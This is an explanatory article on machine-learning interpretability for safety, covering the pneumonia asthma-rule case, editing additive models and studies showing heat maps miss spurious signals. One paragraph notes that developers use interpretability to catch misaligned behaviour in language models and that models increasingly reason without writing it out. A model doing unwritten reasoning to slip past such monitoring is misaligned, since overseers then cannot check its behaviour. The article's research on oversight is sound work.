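# How interpretability exposes model weaknesses, supports safe behaviour in new conditions, and helps people contest and correct learned models

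## What safety engineers ask of interpretability

Interpretability is the study and practice of making what a learned model computes understandable to people. A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of rules a programmer wrote. It may estimate a patient's risk from a hospital record, label an X-ray or continue a text. The most capable models contain millions or billions of numerical parameters. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, object to the phrase "black box" because researchers can read every parameter and understand the arithmetic. But researchers cannot easily connect the numbers to the things people care about, such as why a model mistook a cat for a dog.

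In *Interpretability requirements*, part of the guidance published by the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, Ward lists nine things that interpretability may do for a safety-critical project. It may give insight into the model and its domain, and identify weaknesses, meaning known cases where the model under-performs. It may also increase robustness, which Ward defines as assurance that the system will behave safely in new environments, and help people contest the model and correct it effectively. The other five are predicting future behaviour, understanding accidents, guarding against unfair models, supporting trust and informed consent, and explaining individual decisions.

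Ward gives each benefit about a line and cites a source only for trust and consent. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) has a shorter list with two changes of wording. It drops contestability, leaving only improvements and corrections, and it replaces "behave safely" in new situations with "behave as intended". These differ because a system can do what its designers intended and still hurt someone. Neither list gives evidence that interpretability exposes weaknesses, improves robustness or helps people correct models. Making such claims without evidence was already common when Lipton (2016) complained, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, that many papers proclaim interpretability as if it were an axiom.

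Ward is more specific about who needs an explanation, and when. A global explanation covers a model's behaviour as a whole, and a local explanation covers one decision. For a lender's model, the pattern it applies to all applicants is a global matter, and the reasons it turned down one particular applicant are a local one. Developers mostly need global explanations, because they are trying to predict and prevent bad behaviour across the board. End users and accident investigators mostly need local ones. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, also from York, worked this out person by person:

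| Who | Occasion | Purpose | When | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Approving a system | Confidence, compliance | Before deployment | Global |
| Service provider | Deploying a system | Confidence, compliance, improvement | Before deployment | Global |
| Expert user, such as a clinician | Weighing a recommendation | Confidence, control, challenge | At the decision | Global and local |
| End user, such as a driver | Using the service | Challenge, consent, control | At the decision | Local |
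| Person the decision affects | Receiving a decision | Challenge | At the decision | Local |
| Accident investigator | Examining an incident | Clarity, compliance, improvement | After the incident | Global and local |

McDermid and colleagues based these purposes on their work with developers, industry and regulators, and they say that the links between people and purposes still need empirical study. They also place explanations for challenging a decision after the decision is made, when most people discover that they have something to challenge.

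### Three claims that could fail

*Ethical Assurance* (2021) quotes a rule that if a project adopts a "soft constraint" such as interpretability as a safety requirement, it must link that constraint clearly to a safety outcome. To follow this rule, engineers have to do more than list possible benefits. They have to turn each one into a claim that an experiment could refute, in the spirit of *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020).

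An interpretability method exposes a model's weaknesses if people who use it find groups of cases with a measurably higher error rate, including groups they would have missed with only the model's outputs and the correct answers. A list of mistakes proves little, because every model makes them. The method fails this test if the suspect groups have ordinary error rates, or if people could have found the same groups by sorting the errors in a spreadsheet.

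Robustness, in Ward's sense, concerns what engineers can justifiably believe about a system before it reaches a new hospital or an unfamiliar road. To test those beliefs, engineers use what they can see of the model to predict how it will behave on data unlike its training data, and someone then has to collect such data and check the prediction. The prediction has to be more accurate than one based on test scores alone. An explanation that makes engineers more confident without improving their predictions leaves them worse off.

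Contestability and correction usually involve different people. Contestability is the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision as wrong and have it reviewed and reversed. It differs from recourse, which is advice on getting a better decision next time. The claim to test is that people who receive an explanation get more wrong decisions reversed than people who do not. Correction is the developer's job, and the claim to test is that a change guided by an explanation fixes the fault on new cases without making the model worse elsewhere.

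The strength of such tests depends on who takes part. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds: experiments in which real users do the real task (such as doctors making diagnoses), experiments in which lay people do a simplified version, and evaluations without people, which measure a proxy such as the depth of a decision tree. They regard success on the real task as strong evidence, but this evidence is also the most expensive to get. Proxies are of little use until someone has shown that they correspond to what users can do.

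Developers of large language models have recently begun to make similar demands of interpretability. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems on which it can measure progress (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) writes that Anthropic needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, to catch it during training and use, and to anticipate what training will do to future models. Part of the worry is that reading a model's written reasoning will catch less as models do more of their computation without writing it out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

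### What a test score leaves out

The usual evidence that a model works is its score on a test set. Developers shuffle their data, train the model on one part and measure it on the rest. If h is the model, xᵢ a test case, yᵢ the correct answer and L a function that scores the discrepancy between prediction and answer, the result is an average over m cases:

(1/m) · Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Shuffling the data before splitting them into training and test sets leaves the same peculiarities in both. One such peculiarity is a spurious signal, which predicts the label but has no meaningful connection to the task. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish. Only the fish's pixels are relevant to the label "tench", so a classifier that uses the surroundings is relying on a spurious signal. Its test score will not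 suffer as long as the test photographs have similar surroundings.

Models can fail under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. In one example from *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), a model trained only on faces of black-haired people was less confident on people with grey hair. In another, hair colour was correlated with gender in the training data, and the model's predictions reversed when the test data reversed the correlation. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that models fail this way even on easy tasks where one would expect them to succeed. They traced the failure in simple linear classifiers to two kinds of skew, one geometric and one statistical, that spurious signals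 introduce into training data.

Average accuracy can also hide a model's failures on a slice, even if the world never changes. A slice is a coherent group of cases, such as X-rays that show a chest drain. If a slice includes 2% of patients and the model is wrong about half of them, those mistakes add one percentage point to the overall error. A model with 95% accuracy can easily have such a weakness.

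Both problems arise together when a model moves to a new setting. MIT researchers took the model with the best average performance and tested it on data from elsewhere. Marzyeh Ghassemi, quoted by Jarvis (2026) in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, said it could be the worst model for 6% to 75% of the new data. An engineer can learn little about any one deployment from such a wide range, but even 6% would matter in a hospital.

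Models that work quite differently can also get similar test scores. McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks to predict whether an intensive-care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. The first reached 86.5% accuracy and the second 87.1%. They then applied a feature attribution method, which scores each part of the input by its effect on the output. In the first network, age, gender and ethnicity had scores near zero, and clinical measurements such as the depth of the patient's breaths counted for more. The second gave more weight to age and gender. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, since ignoring such characteristics rarely removes the risk of bias. They also did not show that it would do better in another hospital. The comparison did give them questions for a regulator to ask that the accuracy figures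 would not have prompted.

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, adds that the loss L measures how far a prediction is from the correct label, not how much harm the error causes, and that a low average loss is reassuring only over many cases. A web portal choosing headlines can average over billions of clicks, but a diagnostic model may be used on only a handful of patients, for whom the largest possible error matters more than the mean.

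Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when the statement of the problem is incomplete. For a complex task, nobody can list every scenario in which the system might fail, and a bank that wants a fair loan model may be unable to write "fair" as a formula. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, such as doubt about a missile's estimated position, which engineers can quantify and reason about formally. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) makes a similar point about driving from York to London. A human driver fills in the details that the instruction leaves out, but in an autonomous car the machine makes those decisions. Explanations give people a chance to notice what the specification omitted. By the same argument, some systems can do without them. Doshi-Velez and Kim name postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, where mistakes have minor consequences or people have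 come to trust the system through long use.

### Models people can read, and explanations of those they cannot

A transparent model is one whose actual decision rule a person can read. Rudner and Toner's example predicts salary from age and years of schooling by multiplying each by a number and adding the results. Anyone can work through it by hand and see how much another year of school adds to the predicted salary. But the two multipliers show which factor matters more only if the inputs are on similar scales. Lipton also notes that the link between vaccination and flu risk in such a model can flip from positive to negative depending on whether the inputs include old age. And a rule list with hundreds of lines may be harder to follow than a small neural network.

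A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's behaviour produced after training, not the rule the model uses. One common kind, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to the label. Rudner and Toner show one in which a network identifies a sailboat partly by the ocean around it. The map is informative, but the viewer cannot learn from it what would have led to a different answer, or whether the network would recognise the boat in a dry dock.

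A post hoc explanation is usually an approximation, so it can be wrong. In *Interpretability evaluation*, Ward therefore asks for separate checks on whether the explanation satisfies its audience and whether it is faithful to how the model works. An explanation can easily satisfy its audience without being faithful.

Some systems are only partly transparent. Ward and Habli discuss a DeepMind system for retinal disease in which one neural network turns an eye scan into a map of the tissues and another turns the map into a diagnosis. Neither network is readable, but clinicians can inspect the map, and they follow the same two steps themselves, so the system's overall logic is transparent.

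### Looking inside a neural network

Other methods work on the inside of the network. When a neural network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it on. At a given layer, a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a lorry produce different lists.

An internal feature is a direction or unit in the activations that appears to stand for a concept. The definition includes "appears" because a person assigns the concept after looking at examples. In image classifiers, units in early layers tend to respond to lines, units in middle layers to textures, and units in later layers to whole objects.

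A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. For example, to find out whether a language model represents that a sentence is in French, they collect its activations on French and English sentences and fit a simple formula that separates the two sets. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

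For a probe, the researcher has to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a list of concepts. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few internal features from a large dictionary:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here a is the list of activations, each d is a feature's direction in the dictionary, and each f is that feature's strength on the current input. Training penalises poor reconstruction and the use of many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero on any given input. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is strong. If these are all passages about bridges, the label is "bridges". Der, Kamath and Thompson say in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) that SAEs have become a valuable tool.

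A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", a language model will normally continue with "Mary", and the parts that pick out the name not yet repeated would form a circuit. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching off a part or an internal feature and running the model again. If the model stops producing "Mary" when they switch off the proposed circuit, but not when they switch off other parts, they have causal evidence for the circuit, which a probe alone could not give.

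### Where interpretability fits among the ways to make a system safe

Varshney defines safety as reducing both risk and uncertainty about harmful events, where risk covers harms with known probabilities and uncertainty covers harms with unknown ones. Training a model to minimise average error addresses only the risk. Varshney borrows four strategies from older branches of engineering to address the uncertainty.

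One safety strategy is to leave a margin, as when a beam is built to carry more than its expected load. In machine learning, this means choosing a model whose error stays close to the best achievable even under the least favourable assumption about the conditions of use. Another strategy is safe failure. An electrical fuse cuts the current when something goes wrong, and a classifier can decline to answer and hand the case to a person. Classifiers usually hand over cases that lie near the boundary between two answers, but Varshney points out that this rule is unreliable where training examples are scarce, because a case can lie far from the boundary only because no data fixed the boundary's position. Procedural safeguards, such as audits, operator training and posted warnings, work from outside the system.

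Interpretability belongs to the safety strategy called inherently safe design, which removes a hazard instead of controlling it. An airship without hydrogen needs no equipment to prevent hydrogen from igniting. Similarly, people who can read a model's rule can spot quirks learned from the data and remove them before anyone uses the model. Excluding inputs that have no causal connection with the outcome serves the same purpose. Varshney accepts that these changes may lower the model's score on an ordinary test set, but considers the reduction in uncertainty worth it.

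This reasoning applies only to transparent models. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, say that post hoc explanation and repair cannot count as inherently safe design. By that standard, most of the tools for neural networks would count as audits. Even for transparent models, the argument is theoretical, and it depends on a reader who knows the subject well enough to tell a quirk of the data from a fact about the world.

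## A pneumonia model that doctors could read and edit

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in a University of Pittsburgh project planned to train a model to estimate pneumonia patients' risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. When the models each classed a similar share of patients as likely survivors, their error rates were all within one percentage point of each other.

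One of the eight came from a rule learner, a program that searches records for rules of the form "if the patient has these characteristics, predict this outcome". *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program also produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other patients.

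The rule matched the records. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept their risk low.

### Why the project gave up its most accurate model

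The project's neural networks were more accurate than its rules. On one of the project's two datasets, the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which multiplies each input variable by a weight and adds up the results. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

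The team assumed that the networks had learned the same asthma pattern as the rule learner. They knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining without the asthmatics, but nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also get aggressive treatment and therefore look safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could see the weight and change it by hand.

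Neither of the 1990s papers reports the asthma rule, so the story depends on a later account by Caruana, who worked on the project as a student. The decision meant giving up some accuracy. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, tested 11 models on a separate group of 2,287 patients, and a neural network predicted best. They argued that even small gains in accuracy would probably improve care significantly because the disease is so common and expensive.

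### A model made of graphs

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a model that they hoped would be as accurate as a neural network and still readable. It was a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts this probability to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Each x is an input variable, and each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much one variable adds to or subtracts from the log-odds at each of its values. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of variables, and β₀ is a constant. Doctors can view the single-variable terms as line graphs and the pairs as heat maps. These graphs are the model itself, so their faithfulness to it doesn't need to be checked. Engineers can also read off the most that any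 term can add, which is useful in a safety argument.

Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, describe how a current version of the method fits the terms:

1. The program starts by predicting the same log-odds for every case, and calculates the errors.
2. It fits a very small decision tree to those errors using one variable, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the model.
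3. It recalculates the errors and moves on to the next variable, going round all the variables up to thousands of times. Because each tree uses only one variable, all the trees for age add up to a single age curve.
4. It ranks pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error they could explain, and fits the best pairs in the same way.
5. It shifts each term so that its average over the training cases is zero, and moves the difference into β₀. People can then delete a term without pushing the predictions up or down overall.

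Caruana and colleagues had 46 input variables and kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Of all the patients, 1,542 (10.86%) had died.

| Model | AUC on test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
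| GA2M | 0.858 |

The scores in the table differ by less than 0.02 and have no margins of error, so the ranking matters less than the fact that the readable model did no worse than the others. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues say the old network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which would put it roughly level with the GA2M.

On some datasets, additive models perform worse than less readable ones. Hsiao and colleagues used their additive model to predict where the ground would slide sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. It reached an AUC of 0.88, while a less readable model built from deeper trees reached 0.92.

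### What the graphs revealed

The model's asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did its terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive treatment, and recommended removing or editing the terms if further investigation confirmed this.

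The graph for heart rate exposed a different problem, in how the data had been recorded. It showed high risk at very low and very high rates, and nothing of interest between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range, and that 91% were listed with a rate of zero. The company that compiled the database had stored normal values as zero and, as Cooper and colleagues noted in 1997, missing values too. If a hospital entered a patient's true heart rate of 80, the model would therefore use a part of the graph that was not based on any data.

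Other oddities were harder to explain, such as predicted risk jumping at about age 67 and again at 86, then dropping after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might change people's insurance or how soon they see a doctor, that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, and that the drop after 100 came from having too few patients that old. They did not test these ideas. A reader who knows medicine can think of a plausible explanation for almost any bump in a curve, but the graph doesn't show whether the bump comes from a fact about patients, a correlation with another variable or chance variation in the sample.

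### What an edit does to a prediction

As an illustration, suppose the asthma term is −0.3 and the rest of the model puts a patient at the average risk of 10.86%.

- In log-odds, the average risk is ln(0.1086 / 0.8914) ≈ −2.105.
- With the asthma term, the total is −2.405, which converts back to 1 / (1 + e^2.405), or about 8.3%.
- If the doctors delete the term, the patient returns to 10.86%.
- If they change it to +0.3, the total is −1.805 and the risk is about 14.1%.

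The edit takes seconds, but someone has to choose the term's new value. Caruana and colleagues say that an expert could delete the term or make it positive. No one can determine the right value from the records, because they contain only patients whom hospitals admitted.

Evidence from other diseases does not settle the question either. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* (2024) combined Spanish studies of COVID-19 and found that people with asthma had 22% lower odds of dying. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* (2021) found lower 28-day mortality among sepsis patients with stable asthma, but higher mortality in intensive care among those having an acute attack. Better treatment might also explain the lower mortality in these studies. The pneumonia data record asthma only as yes or no, so no single edit to the model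 could be right for both stable and acute cases.

### Why testing could not catch the problem

The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same care. The asthmatics among them also died less often, so predicting this improved a model's score. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that such patterns are "statistically true in the data" but wrong for the intended use. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes these models' estimates as risk "under current care". The estimates stop being valid once doctors use them to change that care.

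The unedited model was therefore still right for some purposes. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana called it a good model for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the treatment they actually get. The doctors' edit would make those predictions worse.

The model's predictions for asthmatics may have been accurate on the available records, so the pneumonia case does not meet the usual standard for exposing a weakness, which is to find a group with a measurably higher error rate. The doctors foresaw a failure that would happen only if hospitals acted on the model, and nobody let it happen to check whether they were right. The case is closer to a robustness problem, because using the model would itself cause the distribution shift.

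Anyone who knew where the data came from could also have predicted this general kind of fault without reading the model. Ambrosino and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that their data came only from inpatients, and that training any model on them meant assuming low-risk patients would do as well at home. Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption two years later, and added that a trial assigning patients to home or hospital at random would be unethical. The team learned which patients the fault would affect by reading the model. A plain table of death rates by condition might have raised the same question about asthma, but Caruana and colleagues do not compare their graphs with one.

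People who find the pattern may still miss part of it. The 46 variables include wheezing, chronic lung disease and a count of ten diseases, one of which is asthma. If developers delete the asthma variable and retrain, the terms for these correlated variables can take over part of its effect. Caruana advises leaving suspect variables in, letting the model become "as biased as it can be", and editing the terms afterwards. This makes the effect easier to see, but editing the asthma term doesn't change the term for chronic lung disease. Neural networks have no separate terms to edit, so repairing them takes other methods.

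### Editing in practice

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets people without programming skills edit an additive model by dragging and smoothing its curves. The tool recalculates accuracy after each edit, keeps a history so users can undo changes, and lists the variables most correlated with the group an edit affects.

Wang and colleagues tried the tool on the pneumonia model with a physician. They set the effect of asthma to zero, which they called conservative because asthmatics might actually be at higher risk. They also removed the drop in predicted risk after age 100. That second edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool, and the tool showed that these patients were disproportionately women, who live longer. The edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004, which is two more mistakes. Wang and colleagues warn that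 overall accuracy barely changes with small edits, so a tiny change in accuracy is weak evidence that an edit is safe.

Wang and colleagues then asked seven data scientists to edit a model of loan repayment. All seven gave the tool full marks for being enjoyable to use, but they disagreed about what to change. The model gave a lower score to applicants with almost no debt. Five participants thought this made sense, since these applicants may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one because they thought a model should not punish people for having no debt. Another wanted to ask a finance expert first. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

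The Christchurch study by Hsiao and colleagues shows that editing a model can make it less accurate. Their model predicted a lower risk of sliding where the groundwater was very shallow, although this should make sliding more likely. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground had slid at only two of them. The researchers replaced the model's curve for groundwater depth, and several others, with curves that agreed with physics. Accuracy on test sites fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong.

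One of the sites that the edited model got wrong was close to a river and strongly shaken, but the ground there had not moved. The original model predicted this correctly because one of its terms made sliding much less likely where there was strong shaking near a river. Hsiao and colleagues still prefer the edited model's reasoning, and suspect that the original was compensating for something missing from the data, such as soil type. They may be right, but what matters is whether the edited model would do better in a different earthquake, and all their test sites come from the same one. The pneumonia test score was suspect for a specific reason, which was that using the model would change the treatment, but in Christchurch the edited model's lower score may simply mean that it is worse.

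Some recent work treats manual editing as a strength of these models. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), on detecting storm clouds in satellite images, notes that experts can change the model's response in one small region of the data, which they cannot do with linear regression. Other papers favour including the expert's knowledge from the start. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) cautions that an expert may be unable to justify the terms of a transparent model, and *ParamBoost* (2026) lets developers constrain curves during training, for instance so that they can only rise. One of Wang's data scientists also thought that retraining was more objective than editing by hand. But retraining lets all the other terms adjust, and some may take up the effect the constraint was meant to remove.

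## Using explanations to detect reliance on irrelevant signals

The doctors in the pneumonia project found the asthma problem by reading their model. Nobody can do this with an image classifier that has learned to recognise arthritis by a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. Engineers who want to know whether a network relies on a spurious signal usually turn to post hoc explanations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three common kinds in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They concluded that people can use these explanations to confirm that a model relies on a visible signal they already suspect, but that the explanations rarely reveal a signal nobody suspects and do badly with signals that are hard to see.

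### Three kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each pixel of an image a score, usually shown as a heat map. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score for a class would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. Gradient maps tend to be grainy, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

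A gradient describes only tiny changes. Suppose the score for "arthritis" rises as a tag brightens from black to mid-grey, and then levels off. If the tag in the X-ray is white, its gradient is zero, although the model depends on it. Integrated gradients gets round this by fading the image in from a baseline, often an all-black image, and adding up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

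Here x is the image, b is the baseline, i is the index of a pixel, F is the class score, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the full image). The total for the white tag includes the range of α over which the class score was still rising. But the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, however much the model relies on it, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero.

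Concept activation methods use concepts that people can name instead of pixels. In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the user chooses a concept such as "hospital tag" and takes four steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept and images that don't, and record the network's activations at one layer for each of them.
2. Train a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. The probe's weights form a vector v that points towards the concept.
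3. For each image of a class, calculate how fast the class score would rise if the activations moved in the direction of v. This is the product ∇h(a) · v, where a stands for the image's activations and h for the rest of the network, which turns them into a class score.
4. Report the share of images for which this number is positive, and repeat the process with new probes to rule out chance.

Unlike an ordinary probe, the third step tests whether the class score is sensitive to the concept, but the user has to think of the concept first.

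The last kind of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on one prediction. Retraining the model without each image in turn would take far too long, so researchers estimate the effect:

I(t, i) = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i)

In this formula, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the model's loss on an image with respect to the model's parameters, t is the test image, i is a training image, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The result approximates how the loss on the test image would change if the training image counted slightly more. If the most influential training images for a tagged X-ray are all tagged too, the model may be using the tag. The estimate can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues computed it on simpler linear models trained to imitate the networks.

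### Snow and a photographer's mark

Two early cases made these methods popular. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used a feature attribution method called LIME to show that a classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier that separated horses from cars, using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network to divide it among the pixels. The heat map highlighted a photographer's mark, which the researchers then found was much more common in one class than in the other.

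The wolf case was a demonstration, because the researchers chose husky and wolf pictures that would bias the model and so knew what the explanation should show. *Sparks of Explainability* did the same when it repeated the case in 2025. The horse case was a real discovery, but showing that the map highlighted the mark because the model relied on it would also require the map of a model that ignored the mark.

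In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) prepared three versions of a set of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had one, so the watermark carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. Models trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar pictures but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

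Clark and colleagues then made heat maps with five attribution methods, including relevance propagation with the settings from the horse study. On watermarked pictures, the watermark's area got about twice the average importance, whichever version the model had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model, produced similar maps. When they reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had the high values, the models were just as accurate, but some of the methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without a watermark. For integrated gradients, this would be expected because of the factor xᵢ − bᵢ.

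A demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) had a different result. A model trained on pictures with a marker in one corner was 98% accurate with the marker and 63% accurate without it. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the regions whose activations in a late layer raise the class score. On pictures without the marker, this map still peaked in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain saliency map. For a model that had never seen the marker, the peak was rarely there. Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, so some methods may reflect the model's training better than the ones they tried. An engineer who saw heat maps repeatedly peak in an empty corner would also have a reason to investigate.

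### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues planted the signals themselves, so they knew which models relied on them. Their models sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognised ten breeds of dog. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty.

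A model doesn't necessarily learn a planted signal, so they measured each model's reliance with a spurious score:

P[ model predicts j after the signal is added | model did not predict j before ]

Here j is the class that had the signal in training. A model counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, meaning that adding a tag would move more than 85 of every 100 images from other classes into class j. It counted as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

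They then compared heat maps using a standard index of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything over 0.75 as high. The index went into three measures:

- Known signal detection compares a spurious model's map of an image that has the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. High values are good.
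- Cause for concern compares the maps of a spurious and a normal model on images without the signal. This is the situation of an engineer who doesn't know what to look for. High values are bad, because the spurious model's maps look normal.
- False alarm compares the maps of a spurious and a normal model on images that have the signal. High values are again bad, because the normal model then also seems to rely on it.

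For the hand X-rays, the results were:

| Measure | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
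| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. It was best at highlighting a known tag, but its maps also differed least between spurious and normal models. All four methods failed on the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. Results were similar for the knees and dogs, where scores for a known signal ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag and from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. Results for the stripes resembled those for the tag.

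False alarms are as serious as misses. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal models' maps with the ideal map for a model that relies on the spurious signal. For the tag, the similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted on such a map could easily reject a sound model.

The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4 on the hands, so the spurious and normal models' maps were only weakly similar by the researchers' scale. But an engineer usually has only one model, with no normal version to compare it with, and a difference between two maps doesn't by itself identify a hospital tag as the cause.

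TCAV identified the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them by name. It gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the researchers tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, TCAV's scores for spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. They also considered a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

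Influence ranking brought up more tagged training images when the test image had a tag. A common way to check such rankings is to see whether the top training images belong to the same class as the test image. But spurious models did better on this check than normal ones, so anyone who relied on it would have trusted the wrong model.

### What 200 people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge classifiers of dog breeds. They warned one group, chosen at random, that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions, and then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

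| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

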